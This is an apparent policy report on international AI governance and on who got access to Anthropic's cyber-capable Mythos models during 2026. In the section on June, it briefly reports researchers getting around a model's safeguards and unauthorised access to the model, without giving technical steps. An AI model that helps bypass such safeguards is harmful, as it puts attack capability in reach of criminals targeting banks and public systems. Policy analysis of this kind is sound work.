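Costa Rica made the dialogue's most relevant proposal on definitions, calling for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that this could include shared terminology, comparable risk classifications and compatible incident reports. Brazil and South Korea, for example, could then keep different categories but publish a table showing how they correspond. No country would have to change its thresholds, so the proposal is achievable but limited in effect.

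The dialogue may not last long enough to finish even that. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel has a three-year term. The United States sent a White House adviser to Geneva in July, but it had rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI when the UN launched the dialogue in September 2025. CSIS judges that the American position greatly reduces the forum's relevance in the near term. The United States can hold back a UN process by ignoring it, a power that a country like El Salvador lacks even when its own ambassador is chairing.

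### China's new organisation, the G7 and the G20

In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promised the organisation would help align global rules and technical standards.

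Founding members of a new body normally have a good chance to shape its rules, and WAICO might give them more influence than a summit does. The early signs are mixed. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise described the launch as mostly for appearances, with no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments. China proposed the organisation and will probably host it, so China is likely to have the most say over its agenda.

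WAICO could matter more through technical standards. Capelouto notes that Chinese companies helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries then adopted. Few ministers attend the committees that write such standards, but the drafts can end up in national policy. If WAICO's members took a common position there, they could influence risk categories as no summit declaration has.

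When the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Évian in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders. It also included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions. These countries could speak, but only members adopt the G7's declarations. The leaders adopted nine, one of which calls for stronger protection of children online, with AI systems suited to a user's age. They also discussed incident sharing and, separately, access to advanced models.

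In principle, the G7 is well placed to agree on thresholds, because the United States and the largest EU economies belong to it. It already has a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, the Hiroshima AI Process. Ministers welcomed an update to the scheme's framework in May, but the leaders' texts in June did not mention it.

India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are full members of the G20, so they negotiate its texts instead of commenting on them. But the group's main contribution on AI has been its non-binding "human-centered" principles from 2019, which predate frontier models as governments now define them. A government that wanted to discuss capability thresholds there would first have to get them onto the agenda.

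### How many countries are left out

In September 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives, which included the Bletchley and Seoul statements and the OECD and G20 principles. Only the G7 members had joined all seven.

The figure is now out of date. Botswana, Bhutan and Fiji were absent from Bletchley and Seoul but endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. If someone repeated the count today and included the UN dialogue, they would find no excluded countries, because every member state belongs to it. But hardly any of these states has gained influence over a definition.

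ITU's 2025 report puts the number of countries with "no meaningful voice" in AI governance at over 100. This newer figure is meant to measure influence instead of membership. Influence is closer to the question of who shapes the agenda, but it is much harder to count because people will disagree about what makes a voice meaningful. A better survey would record whether each country's delegates had proposed an agenda item or changed a clause at each forum.

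### Which forums can change a definition

| Forum | What non-frontier countries can do there | Effect on thresholds and risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Speak, and endorse a text built on the host's definition | Spread that definition of frontier AI; set no threshold |
| Seoul, 2024 | South Korea co-hosted; others joined a pledge to write shared thresholds | No shared threshold in the New Delhi text |
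| Paris, 2025 | India and the African Union helped shape the results | Widened the subject; set no threshold |
| New Delhi, 2026 | India set the agenda; others spoke and endorsed | Left frontier AI out of the text |
| Geneva, 2027 | Switzerland sets the agenda; others can join consultations | Undecided |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Nominate an expert who comments on drafts | Categories have spread; sets no threshold |
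| Network of AI safety institutes | Members help design tests; Kenya is the only African one | Changes how testers measure, not the limit |
| UN Scientific Panel | Experts from every region write the report | Can describe categories; recommends no policy |
| UN Global Dialogue | Chair, speak and propose | Might make categories comparable |
| WAICO | Join as founding members | Too new to judge; might work through standards |
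| G7 | Invited partners speak | Could coordinate members' rules but has not |
| G20 | India, Brazil and other members negotiate the text | General principles only |

No forum in the table can change a legal threshold or a company's safety framework by itself. Forums can influence these indirectly, most clearly through international standards, which California's Department of Technology must consider when it advises the legislature.

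The table also gives governments without frontier developers reason to worry. They have the most control over procedure at the UN, where the United States feels least bound, and the least in small meetings with companies, such as the second day at Bletchley, where participants discussed what to test before release.

### Small groups and broad forums

Supporters of small groups argue that such groups decide faster, and the dates offer some support. Governments made the Seoul pledge on thresholds less than seven months after first meeting at Bletchley, while the UN took 22 months from deciding to hold a global dialogue to the opening session. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a briefing from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warns that a summit with universal membership could lose focus and make agreement harder. It also argues that countries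 with fewer resources already have a place in global institutions that deal with wider AI questions.

Supporters of broad forums reply that a quick agreement is worth little if most countries ignore it. A government that helped write a rule is more likely to pass it into law and pay for its enforcement. Velasco and colleagues partly agree, since they expect decisions by a universal summit to have influence worldwide.

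Which countries' compliance matters depends on the rule. A limit on what developers may release needs the cooperation of the few governments that have frontier developers, above all the United States and China. Malawi's signature would make the limit fairer but hardly more effective. Rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA need wider cooperation, because if thirty countries require screening and their neighbours don't, a terrorist can order from one of those neighbours. Incident reporting also needs wider cooperation, because an attack may appear first in a country that had no part in designing the reporting form.

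The record of the summits gives little support to either side. The Seoul group was small enough to agree on thresholds in principle but has not produced any. The New Delhi declaration attracted many more signatures but commits governments to almost nothing.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, suggests that an agreement can cover a narrow subject and still include many countries. Velasco and colleagues attribute its success partly to its clearly defined scope. The treaty also grew from a few dozen signatories to every country in the UN, helped by extra time and money for developing countries.

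### The two-track proposal

Velasco and colleagues propose dividing the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, including risks that cross borders. Its members would be a core group of governments, and the leading AI companies would take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would cover AI's benefits and its wider effects on society, and many more countries could join.

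The briefing suggests choosing the core group by criteria such as a country's AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, concentration of experts and regulation. It gives a possible list of fifteen countries and the EU: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of these are non-frontier countries, so the group would include more than the two AI powers, but none is in Africa or Latin America. The list omits Kenya, which belongs to the network of safety institutes, but includes Spain, the Netherlands and India, which were not on the network's membership list.

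Track 1 countries would have all the higher degrees of participation. They would decide their own agenda, and the briefing recommends concentrating political declarations on their track. They would also form the steering committee, which could propose countries for Track 2. The summit would rotate between regions, and the Track 1 countries would choose each host from among themselves, with those in the region bidding. On the suggested list, no African or Latin American country could bid, so neither region could host a summit as India did in 2026. The briefing doesn't discuss this consequence.

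The proposal would strengthen the summits by giving them a semi-permanent staff and a multi-year plan, so someone could follow up on pledges like Seoul's. It would also keep China in the discussion of advanced AI, which the network of safety institutes doesn't do. Its many authors include Bengio, two Google DeepMind researchers, Chinese experts and Sumaya Nur Adan, who also worked on the African agenda, though according to the briefing they don't all agree with every recommendation.

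*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) renewed the proposal after the Paris and New Delhi summits. It aims to ensure that wider public engagement "does not come at the expense of" sustained work on frontier AI. The New Delhi summit makes this concern more persuasive than it was in early 2025.

The weak point is how the subject is divided between the two tracks. Track 2 is based on the assumption that countries outside the core group mainly want to discuss opportunities, and the governments that ranked capacity-building first at the UN might agree. But being in Track 2 would not protect a country from a pathogen made with an AI model's help. Velasco and colleagues say the criteria for Track 1 should be open to periodic review. Adding exposure to harm to the criteria of capability and expertise would admit a few countries from Africa and Latin America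 and still keep the group smaller than the one that met at Bletchley.

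## Who gets access and warning when a dangerous capability appears

When a company finds that its new model is dangerous, a country that doesn't host the company may get access to the model, a warning about what it can do, or the benefit of repairs that others make with it. It may get one of these without the others. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at breaking into software. Access to it changed repeatedly between April and October 2026, so accurate reports written a few weeks apart can contradict each other.

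### April and May: about fifty organisations

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not make it generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the company believed the software industry needed time to prepare.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the scheme that gave selected defenders the model in the meantime. It names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, all headquartered in the United States. Among them are Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

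No government, including the American one, had an automatic right to Anthropic's Mythos model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that federal agencies were still discussing terms. By the end of the month the National Security Agency had access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. The UK's AI Security Institute had access early enough to publish an evaluation of the model's simulated cyberattacks in April, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

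Anthropic then proposed to add about 70 companies, for a total of about 120. On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed this. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) attributes the opposition to security concerns and to officials' fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the added companies without hindering the government's own use. The security concerns had some force, because Anthropic was already investigating a report that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to the model.

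Financial authorities elsewhere were alarmed because banks run a lot of old software. ORF Middle East, a think tank, collected their reactions in an analysis. Germany's Bundesbank publicly called for European access to Mythos. On 23 April India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, held an emergency meeting with the central bank, the national payments operator and the country's cyber response team, and told banks to share threat intelligence as it came in. Singapore's monetary authority summoned the heads of the major banks. On 5 May a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not assume that it would "always have early access to every frontier model".

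The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, did not want a longer list, warning that uncontrolled, broad availability of such models would itself be a risk to the financial system. Access also varied within countries. Sims, Azhar and Bautzer reported in April that several American banks had the model while others were rushing to get it. A small bank in Ohio was also without access, although its regulator was in the same city as the officials deciding who got it. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes the Federal Reserve's vice chair, Michelle Bowman, as saying that "banks of all sizes" had expressed concern about access.

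Some authorities received a warning but no access to the model. In mid-May Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries and central banks from the largest economies. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the board, had requested the briefing. TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026) points out that South Africa has two representatives on the board. India and Singapore are also members, so the briefing would reach them too. But South Africa is the only African member, so countries such as Kenya and Malawi would have to hear about the briefing from someone who attended.

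### June: wider access, then none

Anthropic expanded access to Mythos on 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. The organisations had to meet security requirements before using the model. Anthropic did not name the countries, but Durán's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* relays a list from the Financial Times: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

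India was on the list 40 days after an emergency meeting, though Business Today (2026) stressed that the new partners still had to pass the checks. The list doesn't include Singapore or any country in Africa or Latin America. It has fifteen names, but Anthropic said "more than 15", so at least one is probably missing.

Chatham House wrote on 3 June that the EU had been offered access but that "the rest of the world is excluded". This was more accurate in May than in June, although some of the new partners may not yet have had the model by then.

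On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a successor. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to Glasswing partners. Three days later the company received a US export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Because the company could not check users' nationality, it shut both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

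The order did not cover other Anthropic models. Foreign partners that already had the older Mythos Preview may therefore have kept it.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their method exposed a number of software flaws and produced one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that all of them could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could get from a Chinese developer.

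The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls against foreign users of AI models. Earlier controls had mostly concerned chips. A company can withdraw a model from every customer in an afternoon, which it cannot do with chips it has already sold.

G7 leaders met in France the week after the directive and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind called at the summit for a US-led coalition to set international rules, and that Canada agreed. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, meanwhile invited all countries to join the cooperation organisation that became WAICO. The article says that the Global South was not consulted about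 trusted partners, although India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt took part in some of the summit's discussions.

A Commerce Department letter of 26 June used the same phrase in a narrower sense. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which turned out to be American organisations. On the same day, OpenAI said it would offer a preview of GPT-5.6 only to partners that the US government had approved. The government was now deciding who could use the two developers' newest models.

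The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations and was still talking to the government about the other partners, domestic and foreign.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: 12 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | The public; US agencies still negotiating on 16 April |
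| 5 May | Mythos Preview: about 50 organisations, and the UK institute | Singapore's government |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview: about 200 organisations in over 15 countries, subject to security checks | Any African or Latin American country, going by the reported list |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: no customers | All customers, American and foreign |
| 26 June | Mythos 5: approved US organisations | Foreign partners; all users of Fable 5 |
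| 1 July | Fable 5: the public; Mythos 5: approved US organisations | Foreign partners waiting for Mythos 5 |
| Since October | Newer Mythos models: applicants who pass vetting | Applicants who fail it; regions where Anthropic doesn't sell, such as China |

### How a safety decision became a choice between countries

A capability threshold defines when a developer should restrict a model, but not who should still have access. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattack capabilities, so in April it had to work out a distribution policy as it went along.

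Anthropic started by looking for organisations whose code many others rely on. It estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is a good way to protect the most people with a limited supply of the model, but it leaves out most countries' own systems. Only about sixteen countries have 100 million inhabitants. A payment network that served everyone in Malawi and nobody else would reach roughly 20 million people, far short of that figure.

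The security requirements excluded more organisations, since one that can't protect its passwords might leak the model. The American government then pushed to keep the list short for its own reasons, and finally an order sorted users by nationality. Each of these steps is defensible, but no one had the job of asking which countries would be least able to cope if criminals got a similar model. A process designed around that question would have produced a different list.

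The US government also secured the earliest warnings for itself. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to the US government and to cooperate with it on procedures for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". In its own post, Anthropic promises US agencies early access to important new models, prompt notice of serious ways around the safeguards, and its threat reports before publication, but it makes no such promise to any other government.

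The US government has good reasons to see the evidence first. Because it hosts the developer, it can be held responsible for what the model does abroad, and it has legal powers over the company that other governments lack. But these reasons don't explain why one government should learn before the others about a flaw that threatens banks everywhere.

### The present rules

Anthropic first widened access by selling the model's output without giving customers direct access to the model. From 21 August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Security firms began building the model into their own tools with the same restriction. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a user who receives only a patch can't easily ask for an attack. Anthropic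 also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

Since October, organisations have been able to apply for direct access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels:

| Level | Purpose | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity check and basic account security; target reply in two days |
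| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Background checks, controlled devices and proof of expertise; target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | The riskiest tests, on systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations only, up to 25 users | In-depth review "in collaboration with the US government"; no target date |

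This is far more open than Project Glasswing was in April. A researcher in Nairobi with a passport, a phone and a paid subscription can apply for the first level, and a government's own testing team can apply for the second. The price has also fallen. Suppose the model reads 200 million tokens of a central bank's code and writes 20 million in reply. At the Preview's prices of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, the scan would have cost $7,500. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, $8 and $40, it costs $2,400.

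Nationality still affects access in two ways. First, Anthropic does not serve some regions at all. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) explains this policy, with China as its main example. Ethiopia became a supported country only around May 2026, according to Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (2026), so when Mythos appeared, Ethiopians had no official access even to ordinary Claude models. Second, a central bank outside the United States that wanted to run the most dangerous tests on its own payment system would need an approval that involves American officials. Most defenders won't need that level of access, but the few who do are responsible for the systems whose failure would hurt a country most.

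### How well countries can prepare

Access is only useful to a country with people who can act on it, and the available measures of that are poor.

The ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index, the best-known measure of national cybersecurity, rates 194 countries on their laws, technical bodies, organisation, training and cooperation. Its 2024 edition counted 139 countries with an active national response team, which receives warnings about attacks and passes them on. Thailand's team, ThaiCERT, for example, told its readers about the August changes in *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. The other 55 or so countries have no such team, and may have nobody responsible for noticing such an announcement.

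The index relies largely on what governments report about themselves. It measures whether an institution exists, not how good it is, so a team of four with no night shift and a team of four hundred both count. It also doesn't measure how quickly organisations install security patches. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the public internet, comes closer by counting the machines in each country that still have known flaws. But its scans can't reach a payment server behind a firewall, and a country with few computers will look safe because it has few to count.

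Incident reports are even harder to compare. EY describes ransomware, phishing and hijacked accounts at banks in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Mauritius in 2024 and 2025. These countries have some of Africa's more developed financial sectors, so they offer more targets, but they are also more likely to detect attacks and to require banks to report them. A country with no reported incidents may have had no attacks, or it may have failed to detect or report them.

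For biological risks, the Global Health Security Index, which NTI helps to produce, scores 195 countries on preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, including their laboratories and disease surveillance. The average score in the 2021 edition was 38.9 out of 100, and no country reached the top band, which begins just above 80. The index relies mainly on public documents, so it can show that a country has a pandemic plan but not that its leaders will follow it. The United States ranked first in both the 2019 and 2021 editions, yet over a million Americans died of Covid-19. The World Health Organization also asks governments to score their own laboratories and surveillance every year. This provides more recent data, but governments can rate themselves too generously.

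Low scores matter more in biology than in computing because biology has no equivalent of a software update, which a company can copy to a billion machines at almost no cost. If a model made a new pathogen easier to create, each country would need its own laboratories to identify the disease, its own staff to trace contacts, and a supply of vaccines that had to be manufactured and delivered. A few months' warning would help a country with a vaccine industry much more than one that has to wait its turn for doses. Mythos 5.2 is also Anthropic's strongest model for biology, and the company restricts that ability through a separate programme for life scientists.

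No index counts the government staff who can test frontier models. Anthropic's list of those who attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch gives a rough idea. It names two governments, the American and the British. Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa in 2025. Even if Anthropic had offered Mythos to every African government in April, few could have done what the British institute did within weeks.

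### How much the excluded countries lost

Countries could benefit from Mythos without having access to it. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a ministry in Lilongwe can install the same update as one in London. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, many in software used worldwide. This shared benefit is the best reason for giving the model first to large American suppliers. If Anthropic had divided its limited computing power equally among 190 governments, most of the world's computers would probably have been less safe.

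The benefit depends on someone writing a patch and others installing it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching flaws, not finding them. A spokesperson for ENISA told S&P Global that the existing system for disclosing flaws and distributing patches could become "structurally inadequate". Attackers can also locate a flaw by comparing the code before and after a patch, and AI makes that comparison faster. A wave of patches can therefore leave an organisation that installs them late in more danger than before.

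Rich countries face that danger too. In 2017, malware spread to over 200,000 computer systems and disrupted hospitals across England, even though Microsoft had published a fix about two months earlier.

Updates from global suppliers also don't fix software that only one country uses. MyBroadband reported that most South African firms were left out of early access, and quoted a security company's chief executive who thought this would widen the gap between firms that could test their systems and firms that couldn't. The executive sells security products, so this is probably partly a sales pitch. But the argument seems right for a bank running its own twenty-year-old payment program, which no Glasswing partner had any reason to examine.

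Fable 5, a model of the same class that anyone could buy, was supposed to help here, and for most work it did. But its safeguards redirect many cybersecurity requests, including harmless ones, to the older and weaker Opus 4.8, so defenders without special approval got the weaker model for that work. Fable 5 was also available for only three days before the shutdown in June.

Open-weight models eventually reach everyone. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. ORF Middle East cites an estimate by CAISI that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, and in October Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have arrived in October or November 2026. The head start was therefore temporary,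 which limits the unfairness. But criminals can download the same model on the same day, without safeguards, and an organisation that had spent those months repairing its systems would be much better prepared for them than one that had waited.

Some critics also accused the company, which has a commercial interest in impressive claims, of exaggerating Mythos's abilities. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If finding flaws hardly got easier, defenders outside Glasswing lost less than the headlines suggested, because they could search with older models. But the jump in exploitation mainly shortens the time between an attacker learning of a flaw and using it, which again hurts organisations that patch slowly.

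Early access was therefore probably moderately useful to a bank or ministry with skilled staff and unusual software, and of little use to one that could not keep up with its existing updates.

### Whether small teams can use the fixes

Suppose a central bank has three security staff, who together have about 60 working days a month. In one month, suppliers send 150 urgent software fixes, and each takes half a day to test and install because a faulty update could itself stop payments. The fixes would take 75 working days, not counting time spent answering alarms or training colleagues. Giving this bank Mythos would add to a list of known flaws that its staff already don't have time to fix.

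The model can do part of the work. Many Glasswing partners use it to write patches, and tools built on it can sort alarms and suggest which repairs matter most. A bank with three staff might gain more from that help than from learning about new flaws. But the shortage of people remains, because Claude Security requires a human to approve every patch, which is a sensible rule for payment software. The bank may also struggle to meet the conditions for direct access. From 15 December, even the lowest level requires phishing-resistant logins and prohibits long-lived access keys. These are good practices, but the institutions that lack them are often those that most need help.

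Software that no longer gets updates is a further problem. If a ministry runs an operating system that its maker no longer supports, it can respond to even a perfect warning only by buying new computers.

African financial authorities are trying to share the work. A July report from the Alliance for Financial Inclusion (2026), a network of central banks and financial regulators, describes gaps in how these authorities exchange information about cyberattacks and outlines several designs for a regional system. Its task team has members from at least 20 countries, including Egypt and Eswatini. Leaders meeting in Luanda also received a proposal for a shared cybersecurity centre, with the Bank of Ghana and the National Bank of Rwanda leading the work, according to the alliance's *New AFI Cybersecurity Center will build financial sector resilience across Africa*. One good analyst at such a centre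 could tell twenty central banks which ten of the month's 150 repairs can't wait, which would reduce the urgent work at a bank with three staff from 75 days to five.

Someone still has to turn the proposal for a centre like this into a staffed office. In CircleID's *Africa Is Adopting AI but Who Is Governing the Risks?*, the consultant Abubakari Saddiq Adams makes the same point about national AI strategies, which can state priorities without settling who monitors a system or who is responsible when it fails. Salaries for a dozen analysts would cost a small fraction of the $100 million in model credits that Anthropic set aside for Glasswing, but a centre can't pay salaries with model credits.

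## Whether a small group should set the definitions, and what other countries can do

A shared security centre could help twenty central banks cope with the thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and California's legislature have set, but it would give them no say in those thresholds. Whether they should have a say depends partly on who is competent to write the definitions and partly on who has a right to write them. What they can do is a separate question, because a country may have a good claim to influence but no means of getting it.

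### The case for a small group

People who would leave the definitions to a few companies and governments usually argue that developers know the most about their models, that only the governments hosting those developers can enforce a rule, and that waiting for wider agreement is dangerous.

Developers know most about how their models behave, but Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, a study of states between the American and Chinese blocs, calls frontier models "only partially knowable, even to their developers". OpenAI's difficulty in monitoring Astra is an example. Tran compares AI with medicines. Drug regulators can approve a medicine without a full account of how it works, but they require trials, allow its use in stages and watch for side effects once it is on sale. The manufacturer supplies much of the evidence, and the regulator decides whether it is good enough. Developers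 also know less about the harms than about the models. Malawi's central bank, for example, has a far better idea than any developer of how long the country's shops could trade without mobile money.

The premise about enforcement is stronger. In June 2026 a single American directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, and no other government could have done that. But a government with this power can use it sparingly. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, an article from the University of California research institute IGCC, points out that the White House's June order on frontier model security relies on voluntary cooperation. It argues that Seoul and Tokyo will therefore make the most consequential decisions about AI governance for at least eighteen months. That seems to overstate their influence, since South Korea's fines are tiny and Japan's law has none. The premise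 shows that a definition won't have much effect on American companies until the United States accepts it. It doesn't show that Americans should write the definition alone, since Washington could also enforce one that other countries had helped to write.

Delay is dangerous because the compute used to train the largest models can grow tenfold in under two years. But small groups have also been slow. The US Commerce Department never finished its replacement for the 10^26 placeholder, and the 27 countries that promised shared thresholds in Seoul have not produced any. The Australian Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* argues that regional groups now move faster than global ones. In the version that Huxiu, a Chinese business site, published with commentary, speed depends on how closely members agree rather than how many there are. The EU, with 27 members, passed a binding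 AI law within a few years, while the global summits produced only communiqués. But the EU's parliament, court and permanent staff probably explain more of its speed than agreement among its members does. If so, the best remedy for delay is a standing institution, however many members it has.

A company that discovers a danger can't wait for a conference to agree on a limit, so it needs the power to set a provisional one itself. That is a good reason to let a small group act first, but not to make the group's first answer permanent, which is more or less what happened with the American placeholder.

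### The case for wider authorship

A threshold determines how much danger people have to live with, so those people have a claim to help set it, especially when they get little in return. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Reed (2026) in an interview that most countries without frontier models will by default "capture all the risk" from AI and very few of its benefits. People accept the danger of driving because they get to travel, but a family in Malawi that never uses a frontier model could catch a disease someone made with one, without getting a comparable benefit.

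A pandemic exposes everybody, so if exposure gave each government a veto, the most cautious of nearly 200 governments would decide for all the others, including those whose hospitals would benefit from the model. Exposure to the risk is therefore a better reason to give countries a right to take part in the decision than a right to block it. Governments also represent the people at risk imperfectly, particularly where those people can't vote them out.

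Thresholds involve value judgements, as experts acknowledged in Paris in 2025, and this is a second reason to widen the group. Tran adds that when nobody fully understands a system, standards for calling it safe depend on political philosophy, regulators' capacity and tolerance for risk. California's elected legislators are entitled to make such judgements for Californians, as a defender of the present arrangement could point out, but voters in other countries, such as Malawi, cannot remove those legislators from office.

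Insiders also have their own interests. Tran argues that developers present secrecy about their models as a safety measure when it also protects their lead over competitors. Both can be true, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each matters. Outsiders aren't neutral either. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, warns that governments sometimes burden foreign suppliers with regulation to protect weaker domestic ones, and a government could ask for a low compute threshold for that reason. These conflicts of interest are a reason to divide the work so that no party both measures a danger and decides alone whether to accept it.

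### Measuring a risk and accepting it

Suppose testers find that a model's safeguards fail in 1 of every 1,000 attempts to get help attacking a payment system. Competent testers in London, San Francisco and Nairobi should get about the same figure if they use the same prompts. If one of them gets 1 in 50, someone has made a mistake, and more testing will probably reveal it.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough depends on how much risk a government will accept. If criminals make 50,000 attempts a year, about 50 will succeed. A country with several payment networks and a large security service might accept that in return for a model that also repairs software, while a country with one network and three security staff might not. The two governments can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model should be released, so more testing will not settle the question.

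The two tasks overlap somewhat. Someone has to choose the languages and decide what counts as a failure, and in the Cantonese tests those choices changed the results. Designing tests therefore also benefits from wide membership, because outsiders have local knowledge, though the failure rate itself shouldn't be decided by vote.

The case for letting more countries help set the definitions also depends on the harm. Kenya can decide how many wrongful refusals it will tolerate from a loan-scoring system, and its decision hardly affects Uganda. It can't decide alone how much risk to accept from models that could help someone make a pathogen, because people elsewhere could use those models and the pathogen could reach Kenya whatever Kenyan law says. Joint decisions matter most for dangers that cross borders, which are mostly what the companies' own capability thresholds cover.

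### Leicht's case for giving up on influence

Leicht thinks middle powers can't influence frontier development whether or not they deserve to. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, addresses campaigners who lobby these governments to constrain American and Chinese developers. He makes four main points:

- **Enforcement is weak.** The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act, and a developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask the US administration for help.
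- **It is getting harder.** Using a large market to shape foreign companies works best while the subject is obscure and officials can settle it quietly. AI is no longer obscure, and Washington watches closely who regulates its companies.
- **It uses up leverage.** A government that presses Washington over frontier safety has less influence left for its own needs.
- **It provokes a reaction.** American opponents of AI safety rules can portray them as a foreign import.

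He thinks middle powers should concentrate on deployment instead, which means defending against criminals who use AI, preparing for economic disruption and securing reliable access to the best models. He expects the economic problem to be worse outside the frontier countries. The US government can tax the companies that profit when AI replaces American workers, but Portugal has much less to tax if AI replaces Portuguese workers and the revenue goes to California.

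*Import Imperatives* explains how to buy access and ranks the risks of depending on a foreign supplier. The supplier might raise its prices, so a government should avoid getting locked in to one company. It might ration its service when computing power is short, and since nobody can stockpile AI, the buyer needs several suppliers and some domestic data centres. It might also cut the buyer off, so Leicht recommends secure domestic systems for national security work and a weaker allied developer, such as Mistral, as a fallback. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with developers because ordinary subscriptions guarantee very little.

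The events of June 2026 support him on access. He had described a complete cut-off as a "nuclear option" that would badly damage the exporter's credibility, and America's allies were then cut off for 19 days. His advice is harder for poor countries to follow. Malawi is too small a customer to negotiate a framework agreement on good terms, though it could act on much of his advice on resilience.

Leicht is less convincing when he treats influence over development as nearly hopeless. OpenAI's document for regulators covers manipulation again because the EU Code of Practice requires it. The change is modest, but countries with no leading frontier developer brought it about. Leicht also predicts that the European Commission won't use its enforcement powers against serious resistance, but it has had them for only a few months, so it is too early to tell.

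### Coordination and brokerage

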